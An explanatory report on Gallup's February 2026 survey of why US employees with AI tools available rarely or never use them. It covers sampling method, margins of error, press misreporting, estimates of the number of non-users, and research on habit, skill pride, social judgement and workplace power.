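# Why US workers refuse to use AI: the reasons given in Gallup's February 2026 poll

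## What did Gallup ask, and what did non-users answer?

Many US employers now provide artificial intelligence (AI) tools, mostly chatbots and writing aids, but a large number of employees rarely or never use them. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup asked these employees why. The most common reason, given by 46% of those who do not use AI, was that they prefer to keep working the way they do now. Ethical opposition to using AI and concern about data privacy, security and compliance followed at 43% each, and 39% said they do not believe AI can help with their work. These figures come from Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*, Gallup's article on the results.

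The 46% is a share of the workers who use AI once a year or less and say their employer has it, not of all workers or of all those who avoid AI.

### The survey

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed adults between 4 and 19 February 2026, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, a companion article on the same survey. The respondents worked full or part time for organisations in the United States and completed the questionnaire online.

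All of them belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of roughly 100,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys. People can't sign up themselves; Gallup recruits members by dialling random telephone numbers and drawing households at random from address lists. Pollsters call this a "probability-based" panel. An open web panel would attract people who are comfortable online, making it a poor sample for a poll about avoiding technology.

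Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but those who accept are not a random sample. Gallup (2022) put the panel's typical recruitment rate at about 10% and the typical response to a one-week survey at about 40%. About four in every hundred people invited therefore answer a given survey, before allowing for members who drop out of the panel. Gallup tries to correct the resulting imbalance by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups until the sample matches the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey, on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region.

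Weighting cannot correct for differences within those groups. For example, if 50-year-old graduates in Ohio who dislike computers are more likely than their peers to ignore Gallup's emails, the poll will miss some of that dislike. The web format adds to this bias, because only about 80,000 of the panel's 100,000 members can take a web survey by email, and people without internet access are unlikely to be heavy users of AI. In its 2022 notes, Gallup treats the offline population as especially important when a topic may be correlated with internet use. So if the survey's estimate of the number of non-users is wrong, it is probably slightly too low. It is much harder to guess how this affects the mix of reasons non-users give.

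### Who counts as a non-user

Gallup sorts employees by how often they say they use AI in their role. Frequent users use it daily or a few times a week, and infrequent users use it a few times a month or a few times a year. Gallup counts people who use it once a year or less, or never, as non-users. In February 2026, 28% of employees were frequent users, about 22% were infrequent users, and the remaining half were non-users.

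Kemp describes the non-users as people who do not use AI "at all", which is slightly too strong. In the last quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 49% of workers "never" used AI in their role and 46% used it at least a few times a year. That leaves about 5% in between, so roughly nine in ten non-users said "never".

The other half of the definition concerns the employer. Gallup counts an organisation as AI-adopting if its employee answers yes when asked whether it has integrated AI technology or tools to improve its practices. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the page where the company tracks these measures, specifies that employees answer "to the best of their knowledge". Gallup does not check with the employer. In February, 41% of employees said yes.

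Until mid-2025 Gallup let employees answer this question only yes or no, and in May of that year 44% said yes. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that when Gallup added a "don't know" option in August, 23% chose it and 37% said yes, so some of the earlier answers had evidently been guesses. Among individual contributors (employees who manage neither people nor projects), 26% did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that one in five employees were still unsure in the second quarter of 2026, the same as in earlier quarters.

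An employee who doesn't know that their company has bought a chatbot licence therefore falls outside the group whose reasons Gallup reports. Conversely, the group may include people who have no AI tool to use, such as a packer in a warehouse that has integrated AI to forecast its orders. Kemp writes of organisations that "make AI tools available" to employees, but a company can integrate AI without making many tools available to them. "Refusal" properly means choosing not to use AI that is available and that one could use. The reasons below come from non-users, which is a broader group.

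### The reasons

Kemp published four reasons, each with shares for non-users and infrequent users. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) news report carried by *Fortune*, gave two more, with rounded shares for non-users only. Everyone in the table works where AI is available.

| Reason given | Non-users | Infrequent users | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
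| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 | Kemp |
| Concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 | Kemp |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 | Kemp |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 | Kemp |
| Have used AI at work and do not find it helpful | about 25% | – | – | O'Brien and Sanders |
| Do not feel prepared to use AI effectively | about 20% | – | – | O'Brien and Sanders |

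The table omits fear of being replaced, although non-users evidently gave it as a reason. Jones (2026) wrote in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, an article for the news site Semafor, that employees cited "fears of being replaced", but neither Jones nor Kemp's text includes a percentage. O'Brien and Sanders call job loss "less of a reason" for forgoing AI just after listing reasons that run down to about two in ten, so the share was probably no higher than that. This is an inference from the order of a news story, not a published figure. Gallup separately asked all employees how likely they think it is that technology will eliminate their job within five years, and 18% said very or somewhat likely. That question measures what employees expect, not why some avoid AI.

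A quarter of non-users said they had tried AI at work and did not find it helpful, yet nine in ten non-users said they "never" use it. Both can be true, probably because the question about use is in the present tense. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024, found it useless and gave up can truthfully say that they never use AI in their role. So the non-users include some former users, whose doubts come from experience.

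The percentages for non-users add up to about 216%, so respondents could choose several reasons, and the average non-user chose more than two, even without counting fear of replacement. Non-users therefore can't be sorted into separate habit, ethics and privacy groups, since many of them must belong to more than one. The published shares don't show which reasons go together. The people who cited ethics, privacy or both could be as few as 43% of non-users, if the same people gave both reasons, or as many as 86%, if no one did.

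Infrequent users gave fewer reasons than non-users. The four shares published for infrequent users sum to 121%, compared with 171% for the same four reasons among non-users. The two groups were also explaining slightly different things, since a person who uses AI twice a month is explaining why they don't use it more, not why they don't use it at all.

### Why Gallup singles out ethics and usefulness

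The reason non-users give most often is that they prefer to keep working the way they do now. Kemp's analysis instead examines what distinguishes people who never start using AI from people who use it occasionally. A worry that is equally common in both groups can't distinguish them, however many people share it.

Concern about privacy and security does little to distinguish non-users of AI from infrequent users. It was one of the top worries of non-users, raised by 43% of them, and the top worry of infrequent users, at 38%. The two groups differed more on ethical opposition (43% of non-users and 25% of infrequent users) and on doubt that AI could help with their work (39% and 22%). In a group with equal numbers of each, non-users would make up 53% of the people who raised privacy and security, 63% of those ethically opposed, and 64% of those who doubted that AI could help.

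Kemp concludes that non-users more often doubt that AI suits their job or belongs in it, while infrequent users see some value in it and weigh that against practical concerns. Kemp calls usefulness and ethics the most significant barriers to initial adoption.

The gaps support the description better than they support the word "barriers". Gallup compared two groups at one moment, and using AI may lead people to drop their objections, which would produce the same gaps. A larger problem is whether the stated reasons are causes at all. Neither reason rules out using AI, since a quarter of infrequent users say they are ethically opposed to using it and 22% do not believe it can assist with their work. Kemp also lists the preference for present ways of working among the concerns common to both groups, although its 10-point gap is twice the gap for privacy. That gap is intermediate in size, and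 another analyst might have given it more weight.

### How exact the figures are

Gallup gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 0.9 percentage points for the full sample of 23,717 respondents. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* and O'Brien and Sanders both repeat this figure. The reasons for not using AI come from a much smaller group, so their margin is wider. Gallup's articles do not state that margin, but a reader can estimate it.

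For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With n at 23,717 and p at 50%, where the margin is widest, the formula gives 0.64 percentage points. Gallup states 0.9 because its panel is not a simple random sample, and counting some people's answers more than others' makes the results less precise. The design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins, is (0.9 ÷ 0.64)², or about 2. Gallup's 23,717 respondents therefore give the same precision as a simple random sample of about 12,000.

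If 2,000 of the respondents were non-users with AI available, the simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for a share of 43%. Multiplying by about 1.4, the square root of the design effect, raises it to 3.1 points. The 2,000 is an assumed round number, about a fifth of the roughly 9,700 respondents who would have worked in AI-adopting organisations if the sample mirrored the weighted 41%.

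The true share of ethically opposed non-users could then plausibly be from 40% to 46%, and the true share who prefer their present way of working from 43% to 49%. These ranges overlap, but a better test is the difference between the two shares. That difference is 3 points, with a margin of about 4 points if the answers are unrelated and a smaller margin if the same people tend to give both. So the poll does not firmly establish that habit is a more common reason than ethics or privacy among non-users, and a repeat of the survey could easily put the top reasons in another order. Ethical opposition might be the leading reason in the workforce even though it was not in this sample.

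If there were also 2,000 infrequent users, the 18-point gap between the groups on ethical opposition and the 17-point gap on usefulness would each have a margin of error of about 4 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margins would be about 6 points, still far smaller than either gap. The 5-point gap on privacy would be slightly larger than its margin with groups of 2,000, but smaller than its margin with groups of 1,000.

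All this covers only sampling error. Gallup warns that question wording and the practical difficulties of surveys can add other errors, which no formula can quantify. Wording may matter a good deal here, because "ethically opposed to using AI" could describe someone who thinks the technology should not exist or someone who thinks it should not be used for, say, writing a school report.

### How the press reported the poll

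Semafor published the results as an exclusive on 13 April 2026, and its wording is the least precise. Jones writes that "nearly half" of the workers who stay away from AI object to it on ethical grounds or worry about data privacy and security. The sentence omits the condition that AI was available at work. An attentive reader might infer this from the article's opening, which describes companies rolling out AI to their workforces, but taken alone the sentence seems to describe all non-users in the country, who are half of all employees. The "or" is also a problem, because Gallup's 43% applies to each concern separately. Read literally, the sentence gives the share of workers with at least one of the two concerns, which would be "nearly half" only if almost everyone who cited one also cited the other.

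Jones also reported that 65% of the employees who are using AI saw positive outcomes on their work. Gallup's 65% is the share of all employees in AI-adopting organisations who say AI has improved their productivity and efficiency, "regardless of how often they personally use AI", as Kemp adds. The error matters here because it presents a figure that includes non-users as the view of users alone. O'Brien and Sanders reported the base correctly.

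Semafor's article also says that only 21% call AI transformational. That figure is not in Kemp's text, which says that about one in ten employees in AI-adopting organisations strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done. The 21% may come from *AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary of the poll by the education company DeepLearning.AI, which says that 31% of employees in such organisations said AI had changed the ways they worked. Subtracting the one in ten who strongly agreed leaves about 21%. If so, the figure covers only the people who agreed mildly, not those who agreed strongly.

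The AP story kept the condition about availability and gave the fullest list of reasons, but it broadened one of them. Kemp describes non-users as "ethically opposed to using AI", while O'Brien and Sanders describe them as opposed to AI. A person can think AI is acceptable in general and still object to using it in their own job. The headlines varied more than the text. One outlet ran O'Brien and Sanders's story under the headline *As AI use increases at work, many employees still choose not to use it*, which fits the poll. *Fortune*'s headline referred to "AI resisters who smell their own extinction", which links non-use to fear of job loss, although the story plays down that link.

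None of the three workers the AP interviewed is a non-user by Gallup's definition, so none is among the people behind the 46% and the 43%. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia who expects AI to replace him, uses it regularly. Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana, distrusts it for legal research but drafts diplomatic letters with it. Thuy Pisone, the contract administrator who says "I don't need help" with her PowerPoint slides, uses AI every week for mundane tasks.

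Axios left out the reasons non-users gave. Its report leads with the finding that, where AI is available, 67% of leaders use it frequently, compared with 46% of individual contributors. It then gives the figures on expected job loss. Someone who read only that report could easily suppose that individual contributors use AI less because they fear for their jobs, although Axios does quote Kemp's explanation that leaders do more of the desk work that current AI tools suit.

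## How many workers are refusing AI, and who are they?

Roughly 8% to 10% of US employees have AI at work and do not use it. Around 4% have it, do not use it and say they are ethically opposed to using it. Both figures are estimates based on several Gallup articles, and both are far lower than a reader would guess from the news coverage. The 43% who cite ethical opposition are a share of only those non-users who have AI at work. Applying that percentage to all non-users, who are half the workforce, would wrongly suggest that more than a fifth of American workers reject AI on ethical grounds, which is about five times the share the poll supports.

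### Why most non-users are not refusing

Only some of the workers who don't use AI are refusing it. An accountant who closes the AI assistant every time it pops up in the spreadsheet is refusing. A roofer whose firm has no AI tools is not, and neither is a bus driver whose transit agency has bought a chatbot for its head office, because the driver's job offers little use for AI.

Gallup's questions separate these cases only roughly. In 2025 it asked all non-users, whether or not their employer had AI, for the main reason they did not use it. Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* reports that 44% did not believe AI could assist with their work, 16% said they had no access to it, 11% were resistant to changing the way they work, 10% did not know how to use the tools, 8% felt unsafe using AI, and 10% gave other reasons. So three in five non-users said they either had no access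 to AI or did not believe it could help with their work. Resistance to change and feeling unsafe, the answers closest to refusal, add up to 19%, or 29% with the "other" reasons included.

February's answers look very different, partly because respondents could choose several reasons and all worked for employers that had adopted AI, which excludes most people who would have blamed a lack of access. The 2025 list, as Kemp gives it, also has no ethical option. Someone with an ethical objection would have had to choose "some other reason" or a related answer, such as feeling unsafe. Unless many objectors settled for a different answer, fewer than one in five non-users can have had ethics as their main reason.

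### An upper bound and a better estimate

Gallup's February figures show that 41% of employees worked in organisations that had adopted AI. Kemp reports that 67% of leaders, 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors in those organisations were frequent users. The share who were not frequent users was therefore highest among individual contributors, at 54%, so at most 54% of all employees in these organisations could have been refusing the AI their employer had adopted.

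Non-users with AI available: 41% × 54% = 22% of all employees, at most.

Ethically opposed non-users with AI available: 22% × 43% = 9.5% of all employees, at most.

The calculation assumes that employees know whether their employer has adopted AI and that the four role levels cover everyone. It also wrongly counts every infrequent user as a non-user, which makes the upper bound much too high.

*AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Gallup researcher Christos Makridis, allows a closer estimate because it reports total AI use inside AI-adopting organisations for the last quarter of 2025. In the private sector, 94% of employees whose managers actively supported AI used it at least a few times a year, compared with 76% of those with little support. The public-sector figures were 88% and 78%. Non-users therefore made up between 6% and 24% of employees, depending on the group. If the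 highest share, 24%, applied across AI-adopting organisations, 10% of all employees would be non-users with AI available, and 4.2% would be ethically opposed non-users.

The average must be lower than 24%, since some employees do have supportive managers. Gallup found that 36% did in May 2026, up from 28% in 2025. If about a third did in February 2026, non-users were about 18% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI, or between 7% and 8% of all employees.

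This may be slightly too low, because the people who answered the question about their manager evidently used AI more than their colleagues. The same weighting implies that about 56% of private-sector employees in AI-adopting organisations were frequent users, but the February shares by role suggest an average nearer 50%. Among private-sector workers with little support, 56% were not frequent users and 24% were non-users, so non-users made up about 43% of those who did not use AI frequently. Applying that ratio to the 54% of individual contributors who were not frequent users gives a rough corrected estimate that 23% of individual contributors were non-users.

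An estimated 20% to 25% of workers in organisations that have adopted AI do not use it. These non-users make up 8% to 10% of all employees, and those who are also ethically opposed to AI make up 3.4% to 4.3%. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* puts one percentage point at about 1.6 million people, which implies 13 to 16 million non-users with AI available, of whom perhaps 5.5 to 7 million are ethically opposed to it.

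These numbers also include people who are not refusing AI. In February, 39% of non-users in AI-adopting organisations did not believe AI could help with their work. If they were all right, only about 5% or 6% of employees could benefit from their employer's AI but chose not to use it. That share would be smaller still if some of those employees did not have access to a tool themselves.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out anyone who refuses AI at an employer that has not adopted it. This group may not be small, because people can use AI without a company licence. If 80% of the 41% of employees in AI-adopting organisations used it in February, they make up about 33 percentage points of the 50% of all employees who used it. The other 17 points must come from the remaining 59% of employees, so nearly three in ten of them used AI anyway. As Makridis notes, generative AI tools are cheap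 and need little training, so employees can experiment on their own. Colleagues of theirs who would never use a chatbot are arguably refusing too, but the reasons Gallup published in February do not cover them.

### Who uses AI and who does not

About four in five non-users work for employers that have not adopted AI, as far as the employees know. Most also have jobs that involve little desk work. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 66% of employees whose jobs could be done remotely used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 32% of the rest. The overall rate was 46%, which implies that about 41% of employees had jobs that could be done remotely, and so roughly three-quarters of non-users had jobs that could not.

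The same pattern appears across industries. Total use that quarter was 77% in technology, 64% in finance, 63% in colleges and universities, and 62% in professional services. It was 56% in schools and between 41% and 43% in healthcare, manufacturing, government and social services. Retail was lowest at 33%, so two-thirds of retail employees were non-users. The order had not changed much by August 2026, when Gallup found daily use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and no higher than 17% in the other seven industries.

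AI use differs even more between specific occupations. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a study of Gallup's panel data, found that 57% of people in computer and mathematical occupations used AI frequently in early 2026 and another 24% used it occasionally. Among personal care workers and people who drive or move goods, fewer than 15% used it frequently and fewer than 10% occasionally, so more than three-quarters didn't use it. These figures don't measure how much AI could help in those jobs.

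Senior people also use AI more often, partly because they are more likely to work where it is available. In the second quarter of 2026, 51% of all leaders used AI frequently, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. Leaders were thus about twice as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users, but in February they were only about one and a half times as likely among people who had AI available at work.

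The gap in frequent AI use between income groups has grown quickly. In 2023, between 8% and 11% of workers in most household-income brackets used AI frequently. By early 2026, Makridis found, the share was nearly 46% in households with at least $180,000 a year, 26% in those with $90,000 to $120,000, and only about 19% in those with less than $48,000. Occasional use varied much less with income. A survey that the polling company Ipsos ran with Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, found a similar pattern. The group's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that half of workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no college degree never use AI at work, while 80% of college graduates use it at least occasionally. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

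Age and sex make less difference to frequent AI use than the job does. Makridis estimated how each characteristic relates to frequent use, holding the others equal. Each additional year of age lowered the chance of frequent use by about 0.2 percentage points, so a 60-year-old would be about six points less likely than a 30-year-old to use AI frequently. Men were two or three points more likely than women to do so in most versions of the model. A college degree raised the chance by 9 to 16 points. These estimates cover only frequent use, so the pattern of age and sex among people who refuse AI could be quite different.

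### Are more workers leaving available AI unused?

Gallup has repeated its main questions every quarter, and the answer options for the question about employers have stayed the same since August 2025. The table shows shares of all US employees, taken from Kemp's articles and Gallup's tracking page.

| Survey | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users | In AI-adopting organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
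| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

Between February and August 2026, the share of employees in AI-adopting organisations rose by eight points, while the share of total users rose by only three. Nearly three in ten workers outside AI-adopting organisations were already users, and when an employer buys a licence for someone who already uses a free chatbot, adoption rises but the number of users stays the same. The five-point difference therefore can't be read as the share of the workforce that newly has AI and doesn't use it. That reading would be right only if none of the workers whose employers newly adopted AI had used it before, and if all the new users were among them.

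The share of employees who have AI available at work but don't use it has probably still grown somewhat. If a fifth of workers in AI-adopting organisations were non-users in both months, that share rose from 8.2% to 9.8% of all employees, an increase of about 2.6 million people. But it would have stayed at 8.2% if use inside these organisations had risen from 80% to 83%. The published totals don't rule that out, and frequent use rose by four points over the same months.

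Another possibility is that employers did not adopt more AI, and employees just noticed what was already there. Kemp argues against this for the jump between February and May because the share of "don't know" answers stayed the same. That evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since some people who had wrongly answered "no" may have found out that their employer had AI and switched straight to "yes".

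Gallup compares the 49% of workers whose organisations have adopted AI with the 32% who use AI frequently, and calls the difference an "integration-adoption lag". This 17-point gap does not measure how many workers have AI at work but do not use it, because the 32% excludes infrequent users and includes frequent users whose employers have not adopted AI.

### How lasting is non-use?

Quarterly totals can't show whether the non-users in August are the same people as the non-users in February. That requires following individuals, as Makridis did in the panel study of 33,743 workers between 2023 and early 2026. The study groups people the same way Gallup's articles do. Across 46,067 pairs of consecutive answers from the same person, workers moved between the groups as follows.

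| Group at one survey | Non-user at the next | Infrequent user at the next | Frequent user at the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-user | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Infrequent user | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
| Frequent user | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

About a quarter of non-users had started using AI by the next time they answered, while more than one in six infrequent users had stopped. Overall, workers started using AI about two and a half times as often as they stopped.

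Makridis concludes that growth since 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones rather than from new adopters. About one in five occasional users became frequent users by 2024, one in three by the second quarter of 2025, and one in four by early 2026. Non-users took up AI at comparatively stable rates, and Makridis infers that the supply of new adopters had largely levelled off by mid-2025.

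The conclusion fits frequent use better than it fits AI use as a whole. By the study's figures, frequent and infrequent users together rose from 28% of workers in 2024 to nearly half in early 2026, so the non-users' share fell by about 20 points. Infrequent users stayed near a fifth of the workforce after mid-2025 largely because new users replaced those who became frequent users. In a group of 100 workers divided as they were in mid-2025, about 61 would be non-users, 20 infrequent users and 19 frequent users. At the rates in the table, between five and six of the infrequent users and about five of the non-users would become frequent users by the next survey. The two numbers are close because non-users, though much less likely to make that change, are about three times as numerous.

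For many workers, then, not using AI is temporary. The rates cover the whole panel, including people whose employers had no AI, so some of those who started using it may previously have lacked access rather than refused.

The 75.4% figure is not a yearly rate, because Gallup asked about AI once a year until the second quarter of 2025 and every quarter after that, so the table mixes twelve-month gaps with three-month ones. Multiplying the rate by itself over several surveys would also exaggerate how fast non-use disappears, because the easily persuaded start using AI first, and the people who remain are increasingly those with no use for it or a firm objection to it. Workers in the panel answered only 2.4 times on average, which is too few to show how large that remaining group will be.

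## Why do some workers prefer to keep working as they do now?

Among non-users, 46% gave a preference for how they work now as a reason. This explains little by itself, because almost anyone who declines a new tool could say the same. Workers may prefer their current way because switching would take more time than it saves, they are good at the work or enjoy it, they want to decide for themselves how to do it, or they worry what colleagues would think. Gallup's published results do not separate these motives.

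Preferring to keep working the same way is also an easy reason to give, because sticking with a method that works sounds sensible. Few people like to describe themselves as resistant to change, although 11% of non-users did so in Gallup's 2025 question, which allowed only one answer.

### A worker who makes her own slides

Thuy Pisone, the contract administrator in the AP's story, uses AI weekly but avoids it for things she already does well. Her colleagues told her that AI could make their PowerPoint slides. "I don't need help because it took me time to hone up my skill," she said.

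Pisone uses AI every week but refuses it for one task. Her answer to a question about how often she uses AI would show only the weekly use. Many infrequent users may be in her position, since 36% of them also told Gallup they prefer their present way of working. If AI could do only one or two of the tasks in a job, a preference like Pisone's is enough to make someone a non-user.

The hours Pisone spent learning to make slides are what economists call a sunk cost. She can't get them back whatever she does next, so they aren't a reason to keep making slides by hand. But she still has the skill, and if it makes her quick, AI would save her less time. She also calls herself "a little biased" on the subject, so she may suspect that her preference is partly pride.

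### Habit and the cost of switching

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988. A person who keeps using an old method may have judged correctly that changing isn't worth the trouble, and this is easy to confuse with the bias. Someone shows the bias only when they would gain from switching, even after accounting for all the time, effort and money it takes, and still don't switch.

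Workers who switch to AI have to learn the tool once and check its work every time. In a Glassdoor review quoted by Claims Journal (2026), one insurance employee complained of often spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI's mistakes.

Suppose a skilled worker makes a set of slides in 60 minutes by hand. With AI, she needs 25 minutes to write instructions and arrange the result, plus 20 minutes to check and correct it, so she saves 15 minutes per set. If learning to use the tool well takes her six hours, she must make 24 sets to recover that time.

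| Worker | By hand | With AI, including checking | Saved per set | Sets needed to repay six hours of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 60 min | 45 min | 15 min | 24 |
| Less skilled | 120 min | 45 min | 75 min | 5 |
| Skilled, but checking takes 35 min | 60 min | 60 min | 0 min | Never |

If the skilled worker makes one set of slides a month, she would need two years to break even. By then the tool will probably have changed and she may have to relearn parts of it, so it is rational to keep the old method. If she makes slides every working day, she breaks even in about five weeks, and refusing looks more like status quo bias, unless she simply likes making slides. The less skilled colleague should switch in almost any case.

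The example also assumes that the worker keeps the time she saves. If her manager fills the 15 minutes with more work, she has made the effort to learn and the company gets the benefit. In *Positional Technology*, Keum and Wang (2026) argue that junior employees often face this problem because they gain from AI only if it helps with their own work and their employer shares the gains with them. They consider both conditions unlikely. Switching may therefore not make sense for an employee even when it makes sense for her employer.

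Employers can make AI easier to adopt by putting it into software that people already use. Kemp reports that where AI is available, 88% of employees who strongly agree that it integrates well with their systems use it frequently, compared with 55% of those who do not strongly agree. Some of this difference may arise because people who use a tool every day get used to its quirks and so rate its integration more highly.

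### Pride in a skill and enjoyment of the work

Many workers think their own experience matters more than AI tools. *Workers trust judgment over tools, new AI adoption survey finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 professionals around the world by Pipedrive, a sales software company. Asked what drives professional success, 51.1% credited personal experience and judgement and 15.1% credited advanced AI tools. Among those who did not use AI, more than 76% said they were unlikely to start within a year.

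The same article calls experienced workers the biggest holdouts because more than half of the resistance came from people aged 35 to 54. But that age group makes up a large part of most workforces, so the figure alone doesn't show that experienced people resist AI more than others do. It would have to be compared with the group's share of the whole sample.

There is better evidence that skilled people can lose something when AI takes over the interesting part of a job. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of ways to divide creative work between people and AI, found that several arrangements saved time, but that people's satisfaction and the quality of the work could suffer when they played only a passive part in the early creative stage. It adds that more skilled writers may suffer more from losing the creative part. Someone like Pisone, who is proud of her slides, might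 therefore get less pleasure from correcting an AI's draft than a colleague who never liked making them.

People enjoyed the work less when AI helped with it, but the finding doesn't show whether they also returned to their unassisted tasks less motivated. It doesn't count against all uses of AI, because the harm came from how people and AI divided the work. An employee could, for example, have AI do the formatting and still do the writing themselves.

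### What colleagues might think

A worker might also avoid AI for fear of looking lazy or incompetent. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 people, on whether that fear is justified. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way.

*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster by the same researchers, describes three of the studies. In one, participants predicted how others would see them if they got help from AI or from another source. In another, participants rated employees who had help from AI, help from elsewhere or no help, and judged the AI users lazier, less competent and less diligent. In the last, participants made hiring choices that affected their own pay, and those who did not use AI were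 less likely to hire AI users.

The penalty for using AI depends on the task and on who is judging. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that it disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, and that AI users even seemed slightly better qualified for such jobs. Frequent AI users were also less likely to think other users lazy. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found far less criticism of people who used AI for code or schedules than of those who used it for social tasks. But Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found that reviewers shown identical code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

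While these experiments measure what observers think, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) measured how workers respond. Almog hired 450 American freelancers for a 30-minute job sorting images. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would assess them, and 30% would be invited back at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

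Workers whose AI use was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for those whose use was private. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, so they gave up some of their chance of better-paid work to look less dependent on AI. They did this even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge them only on expected accuracy. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference.

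The freelancers in Almog's study feared looking unsure of their own judgement more than looking lazy, and they had some reason to. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate others, the raters marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

Fear of judgement therefore changes how people use AI, but it is much less clear that it keeps them from using it at all. The workers in Almog's study cut their reliance on AI by about 14%, which is far short of refusing to use it. In a Pew Research Center survey, few workers who don't use AI chatbots gave fear of judgement as a reason. By contrast, *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* cites a survey in which looking lazy was one of employees' main concerns about using AI.

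Both can be right, because a worker who fears judgement can use AI and keep quiet about it. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Reif and colleagues work, says the penalty can lead employees to hide their use. These employees use AI, so they would not be among the 46%. Some non-users may also be reluctant to admit that they care what colleagues think. Pisone is unlikely to fear her colleagues' judgement, since they suggested AI for the slides.

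The penalty may also fade. *Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on how employees react to colleagues whose work AI has improved, argues that using AI reveals less about a person as the tools become standard.

### Control, and the argument about power

Some workers may object less to AI than to having someone else decide how they use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a research review, concludes that AI is more likely to support workers' motivation when they feel it adds to their autonomy and competence. When employers build AI into rigid procedures, workers may simply comply with them.

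Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, argues in *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026) that people's feelings about AI at work probably depend on how much power they have there. To feel good about it, they need a say in when to use it and enough security not to fear replacement or surveillance. Merchant adds that bosses are less accountable for what AI produces. An executive risks little by sending out a clumsy AI-written memo, while an accountant has to answer for a wrong figure.

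Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously list the pros and cons of their employers, analysed comments about AI. In 2026, 53% were negative and 43% were positive, down from 81% positive in 2019. Company leaders were the most favourable group, with 67% of their AI comments positive, according to Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026). Insurance claims adjusters were the least favourable, with 98% negative.

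The complaints only partly fit an argument about power. Of the critical comments, 20% were about AI replacing workers, 14% about employers forcing AI tools on staff, and 10% about surveillance or the use of AI in messages to workers. But another 13% said AI was distracting the company from its main business, and 9% said the employer was moving too slowly on AI, which counts as criticism even though those reviewers apparently want more of it.

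People who mention AI in a review are also unusual. Keum and Wang studied 12 million Glassdoor reviews and found AI terms in only 0.91% of reviewers' comments in 2026.

### Is it power, or do leaders' tasks suit AI better?

A simpler explanation for leaders' enthusiasm is that, as Kemp points out, they do more of the desk work that current AI tools suit. Glassdoor's results partly support this, since software architects, data analysts and recruiters were also among the most positive groups, and many of them don't manage anyone.

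People can dislike a tool that suits their work. Writers and journalists work with text all day, yet they were among the most critical of AI. Allwork.Space reports that people's feelings about AI did not depend only on how exposed their occupations were to it. Occupation and industry also did not explain why only 21% of Gen Z women's comments about AI were positive, compared with 42% of Gen Z men's.

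Keum and Wang provide the best test, because they compare people of different seniority in the same occupation, company and year. They sorted reviewers into seven levels of seniority by job title. Senior people still mentioned AI more often than junior people in these comparisons, so differences between occupations can't be the whole explanation. Seniority was also more than twice as strongly related to mentions of AI in the pros of a review as in the cons, although that result adjusts for certain features of the occupation instead of comparing people within the same one.

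This supports Merchant's argument, but differences in tasks could still explain the result. Senior and junior accountants share an occupation but do different work, as Keum and Wang stress. A comparison with outsourcing could help, since managers who favour outsourcing don't do so because it suits their own desk work. Senior employees listed outsourcing as a pro more often, but the estimate for listing it as a con was about as large, though less certain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rank makes people more favourable.

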